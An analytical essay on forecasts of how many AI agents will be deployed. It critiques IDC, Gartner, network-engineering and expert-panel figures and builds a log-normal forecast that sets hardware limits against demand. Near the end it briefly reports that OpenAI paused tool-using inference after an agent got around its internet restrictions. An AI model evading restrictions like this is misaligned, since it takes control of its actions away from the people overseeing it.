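The forecast of 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028 comes from IDC, a firm that sells research on the technology market, but it spread mainly through Microsoft. Microsoft (2025) cited it in May 2025 when announcing new tools for building agents, and a footnote attributed it to an IDC "Info Snapshot" that Microsoft had sponsored. ITPro's *Microsoft expects 1.3 billion AI agents to be in operation by 2028* (2025) credited the forecast to Microsoft itself, as did Allwork.Space's *Microsoft Unveils New Tool To Help Companies Manage The Coming Surge* (2025), which covered the launch of Microsoft's tracking tool, Agent 365. Microsoft slides from 2026 still cited IDC for the figure but no longer named a sponsor.

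IDC has published at least four other figures since:

| Published | Forecast | For the year | Wording | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.3 billion | 2028 | AI agents | Microsoft |
| September 2025 | 1.8 billion | 2028 | agents in operation | Vertesia, which sells a platform for building agents |
| December 2025 | over 1 billion | 2029 | actively deployed agents | none named |
| Early 2026 | 2.2 billion | 2030 | active agents | none named |
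| August 2026 | 2.5 billion | 2030 | active agents used by organisations | none named |

The September figure appears in *Building Autonomous Agents and Digital Coworkers Quickly and Safely at Scale*, a paper that IDC's Law (2025) wrote for Vertesia. It defines agents as autonomous software, powered by a language model, that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts on them. Planning and learning distinguish agents from AI assistants, so a simple chatbot would not qualify.

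The last three figures come from a model that IDC introduced in *Agent Adoption* (2025). A Chinese-language IDC article describes the model's four categories: agents built into business software, agents that are separate products, agents that employees set up on platforms requiring little or no programming, and a few custom-built agents. IDC expects the employees' agents to be the most numerous by 2030, so the forecast is mostly about configured agents, like the 3,000 that the invented insurer's staff had saved. A chart in the December post refers to agents active per day, which suggests that an agent counts if it does anything on a given day.

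The new model implies far fewer agents in 2028 than the 1.3 billion in the sponsored figures. It starts from 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and grows by an average of 139% a year. At that steady rate there would be about 390 million in 2028, less than a third as many. Faster growth in the early years couldn't close the gap, because IDC expects only about 1.1 billion agents in 2029, 40 times the 2025 number, which is still below the Microsoft snapshot's figure for 2028. The December post doesn't mention the older figure or explain the difference. IDC may have narrowed its definition to active agents or changed its mind.

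IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026) then raised the 2030 forecast from 2.2 to 2.5 billion agents, "nearly 80 times" the number in 2025. That ratio implies slightly over 31 million agents in 2025, so IDC had also revised its 2025 estimate after the year ended.

### IDC's token figures

IDC's model also forecasts how much work the agents will do. Outsiders can test the model only by comparing these forecasts with published data, because IDC's public posts give its results but not its inputs or equations.

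For 2029, the December post forecasts 217 billion actions a day, using 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day at a cost of more than $68 billion a year. Perilli (2026), in *Preparing for the Agent Economy*, repeated these numbers at an IDC event in April. That is 17 tokens, or about 13 words, per action. Google's products alone processed about 28 times as many tokens a day in May 2026, though much of that was search summaries and chat. The cost is also odd, because it implies about $50 per million tokens, when analysts at SemiAnalysis were paying roughly $1.

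The Chinese article's token totals are incompatible with this. It gives 152,667 petatokens (a petatoken is 10^15 tokens) for all of 2030. That is over 100,000 times the daily rate in the 2029 forecast, although the number of agents only doubles that year. Its total for 2025 is 0.0005 petatokens, or 500 billion tokens, about what the routing service OpenRouter handled in half a day late that year. The 2030 total is easier to believe. It is about 950 times the yearly rate that Exponential View estimated for early 2026, so token use would have to grow nearly fivefold a year to reach it.

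IDC may have mixed up units, or counted a call to a model as one token in some places and not in others. Either mistake could have left the number of agents unaffected. But outsiders can test only the token figures, and those are wrong by several orders of magnitude in at least one of the two posts. That is a reason to distrust the other figures too.

Even a correct count of active agents can't be compared with computing capacity without an estimate of how many run at once. IDC's 2030 figures imply about 500 actions per agent per day, but IDC doesn't publish how long an action takes. If an action took ten seconds, 2.2 billion active agents would average about 130 million running at once, which is within the 33 to 171 million that Li and Bye think the chips shipped by 2027 could support. If an action took one second, the average would be 13 million, below that range.

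Nobody could check the forecast by counting agents, either. Microsoft already reports the number of agents in its own registry, but other vendors would need to use the same definition and remove duplicates and inactive agents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives an example of the difficulty. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted attention in January 2026 for having more than 1 million agents, but security researchers then found that people had directed most of the activity.

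### Gartner on adoption and cancellation

Gartner forecasts shares rather than numbers of agents. According to a brief on the website smarthumain, Gartner expects 33% of business software to include agentic AI by 2028, up from under 1% in 2024. But in its best-known forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls.

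The two forecasts are compatible because one covers software products and the other covers companies' projects. A software maker can add an agent to its accounting package while half of its customers abandon attempts to build their own. Cancellations on that scale would also matter less than the headline figure suggests. If the number of agents grew 139% a year, as in IDC's model, removing 40% of them would set the total back by about seven months.

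Whether the cancellation forecast comes true depends on which projects count, which Gartner's press release doesn't specify. Suppose companies cancel a quarter of their live projects every year. By the end of 2027, they would have cancelled 51% of the projects that were running in June 2025, and Gartner would be right. But if companies also started new projects at a rate that doubled every year, they would have cancelled only about 22% of those started between June 2025 and the end of 2027, because most would be recent. If the forecast covers only these new projects, it would be wrong.

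The published evidence behind the forecast is thin. Digitalisation World's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled* mentions a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, who are not a random sample of companies. Later evidence supports part of Gartner's reasoning. In IDC's July 2026 survey, 67% of enterprises had exceeded their budget for agents by more than 10% in the past year. However, about half of the enterprises that overspent had postponed other IT projects to compensate, and 43% had cut staff. At least some companies were cutting elsewhere to keep their agents, which does not fit Gartner's argument about costs.

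Gartner has also forecast that 40% of business applications will have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a site that collects AI statistics. This is a higher share than the 33% forecast and comes two years earlier, so Gartner has either become more optimistic or used a looser definition of an agent. IDC similarly predicted in its December post that agentic automation will improve over 40% of business applications by 2027.

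The 2026 forecast comes due first, but checking it would require a list of all business applications, a rule for whether a payroll system with 100,000 customers counts the same as one with ten, and a test for what qualifies as an agent. Gartner says that vendors practise "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and assistants as agents. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) gives Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI had a genuine product. The share of applications with agents would be much lower by that standard than by vendors' descriptions.

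### Two to five trillion agents

The largest forecast comes from engineers who study networks. *When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) projected that the number of AI agents would rise from 50–100 billion in 2026 to 2–5 trillion in 2036. The paper counts chatbots, AI units embedded in devices, and microservices, which are small programs that each do one job inside a larger application, so a single phone or factory sensor could contain dozens of agents. Its figure for 2026 is more than 700 times what IDC's growth rate gives.

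Their main formula multiplies the number of internet-connected devices by the number of agents per device:

Agents = 25 billion × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10)

Here t is the number of years after 2026. In the first part of the formula, the number of devices grows 5% a year, to 41 billion in 2036. In the rest, the number of agents per device grows from 2 to 100. Multiplying the two gives 4.1 trillion agents. The number of devices grows by a factor of 1.6 and the number of agents per device by a factor of 50, so nearly all of the forecast growth comes from assuming that each device will have 100 agents. With ten agents per device, the forecast would be about 400 billion.

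The paper's sources for its assumed ratios include a 2023 report on connected devices and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes one model and does not forecast agent numbers. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues say they checked their model against industry data for 2015 to 2023, but those data measure devices and internet traffic, and there were no counts of agents to check against.

They also fitted two curves that level off, both with a ceiling of 5 trillion, the top of their range. The logistic curve, with their growth rate of 0.4 and a start of 50 billion, reaches about 1.8 trillion in 2036, slightly below the bottom of the range. Their Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-shape that rises quickly and levels off slowly, is

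Agents = K × e^(−e^(B − rt))

with K as the ceiling and r as the growth rate. To start from A₀ agents, B has to equal ln(ln(K/A₀)). The paper gives ln(K/A₀), which leaves out one logarithm. With K at 5 trillion and A₀ at 50 billion, the published formula starts in 2026 with far less than one agent in the world. At the same growth rate of 0.4, it reaches 0.8 trillion in 2036, while the corrected formula reaches 4.6 trillion.

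No census could confirm the paper's number of agents, but its forecast of internet traffic, which depends on that number, is easier to check. The model assumes that each agent uses 2 gigabytes a day, which gives 100 exabytes a day for 2026 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The paper's own review of earlier research puts traffic in 2026 at 0.5 to 1 exabyte a day. So either there are far fewer agents than the paper forecasts, or each uses about a hundredth of the data that the model assumes. The forecast of trillions of agents is a scenario for planning networks, and is useful only to someone who accepts the assumption of 100 agents per device.

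### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

Expert panels mostly forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. These forecasts don't estimate how many systems will be deployed, and experts expect a long delay between AGI and its deployment. Sarma and colleagues discuss a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work, was 2116.

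The 69-year difference is an unreliable estimate of how long deployment takes. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same event can move the answer by ten to 15 years. The answers also changed sharply within a year. Compared with the previous year's survey, the date for AI outperforming people was 13 years earlier and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier. The difference between the two dates in that previous survey was 104 years.

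The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The panel puts the same questions to experts and to "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

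Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and have them scored, has much earlier dates. In July 2026 it showed August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI, based on around 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI, based on around 1,900. The dates differ partly because the definitions do. Metaculus questions resolve when a system passes specified tests, some of which involve robotics. The institute's definition requires an AI to be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is harder and depends on panellists agreeing that it has happened.

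The institute's panel also forecasts AI adoption and electricity use, which are closer to deployment. Official statistics exist for both, so these forecasts can be scored if each question specifies the exact series. If a panellist had given a 90% interval in early 2025 of 8% to 13% for the share of American businesses using AI at the end of the year, the forecast would score 5 on the Census Bureau's old question (about 10%) and 105 on the broader question that replaced it in November (about 18%), under the interval scoring rule, where lower scores are better. Electricity questions have a similar problem because the Berkeley laboratory revises its estimates for data centres, and its totals don't separate AI from other computing.

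*Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, asked experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, and how large their population might become. Counting such minds would raise the same problem as counting agents. If the insurer's claims assistant had experiences, there could be one mind for the set of weights, 600 for the afternoon's sessions, or thousands for a full day's sessions. There is also no accepted test for whether a system has experiences, so nobody could score the forecast even after its date had passed.

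### Scoring judgement forecasts

Scoring a forecast of a yes-or-no event requires a probability. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to Gartner's cancellation forecast would score 0.09 if it came true and 0.49 if it didn't, while one who always said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Gartner said the cancellations "will" happen. Taken literally, this is a probability of 100%, which would score 0 if they happened and 1 if they didn't, but Gartner's analysts surely don't mean they are certain.

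| Forecast | What it covers | Stated uncertainty | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Active agents in organisations | None | A count across all vendors, which nobody makes |
| Gartner | Shares of projects and of applications | None | Agreed lists of projects and applications |
| Refai-Ahmed and colleagues | Agents of any kind, including microservices | A range, without a probability | Nothing available |
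| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Date by which most panellists agree AGI exists | Probabilities | A later vote of the panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, adoption and electricity | Shares and quantities | Medians across the panel | Official statistics, if the series stays the same |
| Metaculus | Date by which a system passes set tests | A probability for each date | Written criteria |

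Forecasters also have different incentives. Companies that sell tools for building agents sponsored both of IDC's figures for 2028, each of which was more than three times what IDC's own later model implies. This could happen without the sponsors influencing the analysis, since a company can choose to pay for and publicise the most impressive figure. Refai-Ahmed works for AMD and Tatipamula for Ericsson, companies that sell the chips and network equipment that trillions of agents would need. Forecasters on Metaculus gain nothing from a high number unless it is right. Experts on a panel may have a stake in AI companies or in warning about them, but using the median limits the effect of any one person.

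Better incentives have not made the panels accurate. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results come from tests of ability and may not carry over to deployment, where some earlier forecasts were too low and others too high. Dean projected too few chips for 2026, while OpenAI expected to reach 1 billion weekly users months before it did.

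It takes many resolved questions to tell a poor forecaster from an unlucky one. A forecaster with well-calibrated 90% intervals will still miss five or more out of 20 independent questions about 4% of the time. Questions about AI are rarely independent. If one new model does far better than expected, it can push the outcomes of ten questions above their intervals at once. Twenty resolved questions may then contain little more information than two or three independent ones.

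Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how reliable its methods are. Their review deserves some caution because language models drafted most of its text, though the researchers checked and revised it. They also list as a limitation that forecasts can affect the events they predict. This matters particularly for forecasts of agent numbers. A manager who reads that there will be 1.3 billion agents by 2028 may order some to avoid falling behind, and a vendor can add millions by switching them on for every customer, as OpenAI did when it turned on its dots by default in business workspaces.

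They recommend, among other things, that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They also recommend asking conditional questions, so that a forecast shows how the outcome depends on a decision or event. For deployment, a forecasting platform could ask how many agents Microsoft will report in Agent 365 at the end of 2028, first if the price of running a frontier model halves each year and then if it stays the same. Microsoft's quarterly results would settle the question as long as the company kept publishing the number.

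## Combining hardware limits and adoption in one forecast

None of the analyst firms gives a probability interval for the number of agents, but a forecaster can build one from Li and Bye's hardware estimate and guesses about demand. The example below forecasts how many agents will be running on frontier models worldwide, on average, at the end of 2027. It calculates demand and the hardware limit separately and takes the smaller.

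### Inputs for the end of 2027

All the input ranges are illustrative, and each stands for a 90% interval.

| | Low end | High end | Median | Variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption among 1 billion knowledge workers | 10% | 50% | 22% | 0.239 |
| Average number of agents running per adopter | 0.03 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.960 |
| **Demand** | 6 million | 770 million | 67 million | 2.199 |
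| Agents the chips could run | 33 million | 171 million | 75 million | 0.250 |
| Share of the chips available for agents | 20% | 80% | 40% | 0.178 |
| **Hardware limit** | 10 million | 88 million | 30 million | 0.428 |

The calculation treats the number of knowledge workers as known, though one billion is a round number, ten times the American total. The adoption range is wide because early survey data can't show where an adoption curve will level off.

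The low end for agents per adopter means five hours of agent work a week, and the high end means three agents running nonstop. OpenAI's researchers each had about one agent running on average in August 2026. Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day in the spring of 2026. An agent writing 35 tokens a second takes eight hours to produce that many, so each employee had a third of an agent running on average. The median of 0.3 therefore implies that by the end of 2027 more than 200 million adopters will use agents about as heavily, on average, as Meta's employees did, which is a lot to expect.

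The range of 33 to 171 million comes from projected memory shipments and assumes that every chip runs agents nonstop. The share available for agents adjusts for training, other AI work, chips not yet installed and idle hours. Li and Bye assumed a share of 20% for inference that customers pay for. The high end of 80% is generous, because it would mean that nearly every installed chip was running agents.

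### Multiplying the ranges

Multiplying the two low ends gives a demand of 3 million agents, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.5 billion. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because adoption and agents per adopter are unlikely to both be at the bottom or both at the top of their ranges. Multiplying the midpoints (30% and 1.5 agents) is also a mistake. It gives 455 million, nearly seven times the median, because the midpoint of a range from 0.03 to 3 is about 50 times the bottom but only half the top.

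The usual solution is to treat each input as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and when independent quantities are added, their variances add too. A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the range gives the median and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm directly:

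median = √(low × high)

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

For adoption, the median is √(0.1 × 0.5) = 22.4%, and σ is ln(5) ÷ 3.29 = 0.489, so the variance is 0.239. For agents per adopter, σ is ln(100) ÷ 3.29 = 1.400, so the variance is 1.960. The variance of demand is the sum of the two, 2.199, so its σ is 1.483. Dividing and multiplying the median of 67 million by e^(1.645 × 1.483) = 11.5 gives an interval of about 6 million to 770 million.

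Agents per adopter accounts for 1.960 of the total variance of 2.199, or 89%, because its range spans a factor of 100 and adoption's spans a factor of only five. Better adoption surveys would therefore help very little. Even if the adoption rate were known exactly, the interval would still run from 7 to 670 million. Reducing the range for agents per adopter to a factor of 10 around the same median would narrow the interval to 16–270 million. Companies don't publish the records that could do this, such as how many hours a week each customer's agents run.

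The same steps give the hardware limit a median of 30 million and an interval of 10 to 88 million. The top of that interval is slightly too high because the log-normal distribution puts the share of chips available above 100%, which is impossible, in about 1.5% of cases.

### Taking the smaller limit

A Monte Carlo simulation of this forecast keeps the smaller of demand and the hardware limit in each draw. The logarithm of demand minus the logarithm of the hardware limit has a median of ln(67 ÷ 30) = 0.80 and a variance of 2.199 + 0.428 = 2.627, so its standard deviation is 1.62. Hardware is the limit when this difference is positive, which happens in 69% of draws because the difference follows a bell curve centred 0.80 ÷ 1.62 = 0.495 standard deviations above zero.

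The number of agents deployed has a median of 23 million and a 90% interval from 5.5 to 69 million. The median is lower than the medians for demand and hardware because a low value of either one is enough to limit deployment. The bottom of the interval comes mostly from draws in which few people want agents, while the chips' capacity mostly determines the top. If the chips can run only 60 million agents, deployment is the same whether demand is 300 million or 770 million.

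So the 69% depends on the guess about how much each adopter will use. At the median values of the other inputs, demand equals the hardware limit when the average adopter has 0.13 agents running, or about 23 hours of agent work a week. A forecaster who expects most adopters to use less than that should expect demand to be the limit.

### When the inputs move together

The arithmetic so far assumes the inputs are independent, and they probably aren't. If agents become much more reliable, more people will adopt them and each adopter will run more of them. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of adoption and agents per adopter widens the demand interval to between 4 million and 1.1 billion. The correlation could also be negative, since the last people to adopt a product tend to use it lightly. At −0.5, the interval narrows to between 9 million and 510 million. The median stays at 67 million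 in both cases.

Demand and hardware are also likely to move together, because companies buy more chips when customers are waiting for capacity. A correlation of 0.5 between the two raises the median forecast from 23 million to 26 million deployed agents.

Estimates can also be correlated because they share data. Epoch AI uses its counts of chips sold to estimate how much memory, packaging and processor silicon the chip makers use, and it warns that any error in those counts carries through to everything calculated from them. If a forecaster used the counts to estimate both the number of agents and the electricity they need, an error in the counts would push both estimates in the same direction, so their agreement would be little evidence that either was right. A forecaster can account for this by drawing the uncertain count once in each simulation run and using that value throughout. Epoch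 AI's supply-chain simulation does this by calculating every chip's component use within each draw before reporting a median and a 90% interval.

### Reading a scenario range as an interval

Epoch AI gives no probability for its range of 33 to 171 million. Using it as a 90% interval assumes that the true value has a 10% chance of falling outside the range, that it is as likely to fall above the range as below it, and that values near 75 million are more likely than values near either end. The published method supports none of these assumptions. The range could be narrow because Li varied only a few of the inputs, in which case the chance of a value outside it would be much greater than 10%.

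A forecaster can at least find out how much the assumption matters. Treating the range as a 50% interval instead gives the second-to-last row of this table, and the last row replaces the generous 20–80% share of chips with 10–50%:

| Assumptions | Median agents deployed | 90% interval | Draws in which hardware is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as first stated | 23 million | 5.5–69 million | 69% |
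| Demand and hardware correlated at 0.5 | 26 million | 5.6–83 million | 73% |
| 33–171 million is a 50% interval | 20 million | 3–119 million | 66% |
| 10–50% of chips available | 14 million | 4–44 million | 80% |

The choice of probability mostly changes the width of the interval, and the share of chips mostly changes its centre. All four medians are below the bottom of the published range because that range assumes every chip is running agents.

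A safer alternative is to treat the two ends of the range as separate scenarios and make a forecast for each. If the chips could run 33 million agents in total, the median hardware limit would be 13 million, and if they could run 171 million, it would be 68 million. Anyone who later learns more about the chips can then choose between the two forecasts without having to remove a probability that was assumed rather than estimated.

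### Shortage or glut

Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides of whether hardware or adoption will limit deployment. In May 2026, it expected demand for tokens to overtake supply soon, if it hadn't already, because demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. It expected the price of tokens from large models to rise as a result. Most users would move to smaller, cheaper models, and companies would keep the largest ones for work such as programming, where better answers justify the cost.

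How soon demand exceeds capacity depends on assumptions that could easily be different. If the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 6 billion tokens a second for typical agent requests, and companies used a fifth of them to serve customers, capacity was 1.2 billion tokens a second. Models worldwide were generating perhaps 560 million a second in early 2026. At Epoch AI's growth rates, demand catches up with capacity in about eight months, so the shortage would start in the autumn of 2026. If demand grows only fivefold a year, which is closer to Google's recent figures, it takes two years. Older chips would add some capacity and postpone both dates.

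The evidence from late 2026 mostly points to a shortage. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in November. Microsoft also reported that demand for its own services exceeded supply. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions, which use up capacity fastest, now dominate traffic on the chips that serve customers.

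In October, Li and Bye looked further ahead and asked whether there would be enough work for the agents. If 20% of the computing power shipped through 2027 served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To reach the $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion range in 15 months, it would have to grow 11- to 19-fold a year.

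The May and October analyses disagree less than they seem to. If revenue grows fivefold a year to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, it would be about $134 billion a year in October 2026. If demand at constant prices instead grew tenfold a year from there, as in the May analysis, revenue would reach $2.4 trillion by the end of 2027, just short of what it would take to sell all the capacity in the October analysis at current prices. At the 6.7-fold growth of Google's token total, revenue would reach only $1.4 trillion, so more typical growth would leave much of that capacity unsold. The May analysis starts from the chips sold by the end of 2025, while the October one adds the much larger shipments expected in 2026 and 2027, so there could well be a shortage first and a glut later.

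Frontier agents may also not be useful enough yet to create demand on that scale. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index (Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra), on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. However, the tasks came from only one employer, and agents can sell well without being able to replace anyone.

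The October figures also point to a problem with the illustrative forecast. Dividing $2.6–5.3 trillion by a fifth of 33–171 million agents gives at least $76,000 a year per agent, or about $9 an hour. At that price, the median demand of 67 million agents would cost customers $5.1 trillion a year, which they are very unlikely to spend by the end of 2027. The demand range therefore makes sense only if prices fall a long way first. At October 2026 prices, demand would probably limit deployment.

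### How prices respond

A higher price can resolve a shortage by reducing demand, so that customers don't have to wait. How far the price has to rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the price halves use. If customers want 67 million agents and the chips can run 30 million, demand is 2.2 times supply. The price then has to rise 2.2-fold if the elasticity is 1, fivefold if it is 0.5, and 1.5-fold if it is 2.

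In a glut, providers cut prices until customers use the spare capacity. If customers want 10 million agents at the current price and providers have room for 30 million, the price will fall to a third of its current level if the elasticity of demand is 1, or to a ninth if it is 0.5. Some chips stay idle only if the price falls to what it costs to run them. Above that price, the number of agents running is close to the hardware limit in a glut as well as in a shortage, but companies earn less in a glut. A forecaster can therefore be right about the number of agents and wrong about whether the industry makes money.

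Prices are also falling for technical reasons. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

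The cost of a given score falls 66% a quarter when the score is first reached, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until its rivals catch up. At the slower rate, the cost would fall about sevenfold over the five quarters to the end of 2027, and at the average rate it would fall 24-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used a different set of past prices and found a decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, or 7- to 18-fold over the same period.

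Readers of Roodman and Bye's article doubted that these rates apply to the market as a whole. One pointed out that a company using agents also pays for retries, checking and the person who approves the result, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. Another noted that investors are covering the AI companies' losses, so some low prices may be subsidized. If either is right, demand will respond less than the test prices suggest.

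Cheaper AI both raises and lowers demand for the largest models. People find new uses for models of a given size as they improve, but smaller models also become good enough to replace larger ones in existing uses. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that lower prices "lead to much more use", but his example was the fall in the price of a token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and token use can grow without more frontier agents. *The Price of Progress* reports that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to use, so customers who always want the best model may see hardly any of the 13-fold fall.

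Falling prices would lower the October revenue figure only to the extent that they reflect thinner profit margins. If a chip runs 24 times as many agents of the same quality, each at a twenty-fourth of the price, it brings in the same revenue. If the price falls 24-fold because companies undercut each other, and the chip still runs the same number of agents, the $2.6–5.3 trillion shrinks to $110–220 billion.

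### Investment, compute and automation in one model

In the illustrative forecast, the number of chips is the same whether customers want 10 million agents or 500 million. In reality, investors respond to demand. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, represents this response as a loop in which spending buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power.

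The model measures computing power in effective FLOP, which are ordinary operations multiplied by software efficiency. Chips wear out, and spending adds new ones. Better hardware improves only the chips bought afterwards, but better software also improves those already installed. A more efficient algorithm released in December 2027 could therefore raise the hardware limit at once, while a better chip would raise it only after being installed in data centres.

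Training compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do. That share stays at its starting level until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase until AI can do every task. For example, suppose AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, the share begins to rise at 10^28 effective FLOP, and full automation needs 10^34. A training run of 10^31 is halfway between those two points in powers of ten, so AI can do 10% + 90% × 0.5 = 55% of tasks.

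The remaining compute runs "digital workers", and the number on each task is:

Digital workers = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute one worker needs

Harder tasks require more compute per digital worker. If a task calls for more training than the largest model has had, the model can make up some of the difference by working longer, which uses still more compute. A task that needs *x* times the training of the largest run takes *x*^*m* times as much compute per worker, with *m* between about 1 and 2. If *m* is 2, chips that could supply 1,000 digital workers for an ordinary task could supply only ten for a task that needs ten times the training of the largest run. This is one way there could be a glut of agents for routine work and a shortage for the hardest work at the same time.

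Two features of GATE slow the loop. Tasks are complements, so the tasks people still perform limit total output even when AI labour is plentiful for the others. And each extra unit of computing power costs more when the whole world is buying quickly, because factories can't expand at will. That rising cost has roughly the same effect as the higher token price in a shortage.

In GATE, a single hypothetical planner decides how much to invest and where to deploy digital workers to maximise the value of future consumption, and the model has no adoption rate. It leaves out corporate caution and procurement delays, so it probably deploys AI faster than real companies would. Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. GATE also has two optional settings that usually reduce investment. In one, investors are unsure how much compute is needed for automation, and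 in the other they ignore the benefits of research that go to everyone else.

The model leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work that automation might create, and productivity growth unrelated to AI. Its results are scenarios, since they depend on parameters that users choose in an online version. GATE is most useful for showing the direction of the feedback between demand and hardware. It gives a reason to expect the two to be correlated over several years, but the feedback will have had little effect by the end of 2027, because most of the memory for chips in that period comes from production that companies have already planned.

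### Events that trends leave out

Curves fitted to past growth don't account for a company or government deciding to stop, as several did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in the training that prepares its latest models for release. The Press Trust of India reported that in September the company said it would pause training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety tests.

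These pauses affect the two limits differently. A pause in training frees chips, which could then run more agents. A cancelled release doesn't change how many chips are available but keeps customers on an older model, which may reduce demand. Agents are inference with tools, so a pause of the third kind would stop a developer's best agents if it covered customers, however many chips the developer had. The pauses of 2026 seem to have been short, since by mid-November Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that OpenAI had shelved.

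Grid connections are a slower obstacle. If a state such as Texas paused new connections, chips already made would be stored or sent elsewhere. A pause that kept a tenth of the world's chips out of service at the end of 2027 would lower the median hardware limit from 30 to 27 million agents. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs, and owners who found power in another state would have fewer chips out of service. A pause in several states would be more serious, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

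Export controls mainly change where agents run. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its AI systems substantially by 2030, but thinks the controls constrain Huawei's most important ways of scaling up. It estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A forecast for China alone would therefore need its own hardware limit. Disruption in Taiwan, where TSMC packages most of the world's AI chips, would lower the limit everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

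Funding could also run out if investors stopped believing there would be enough demand to use the chips. Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power at the frontier.

A forecaster can include such events by giving each one a probability and an effect. For example, a 20% chance that something halves the hardware limit by the end of 2027 lowers the median number of deployed agents from 23 to 21 million and moves the interval from 5.5–69 million to about 5–65 million. The change is small because the original interval was already wide and four fifths of the draws are unaffected. If the event happens, the median is 13 million.
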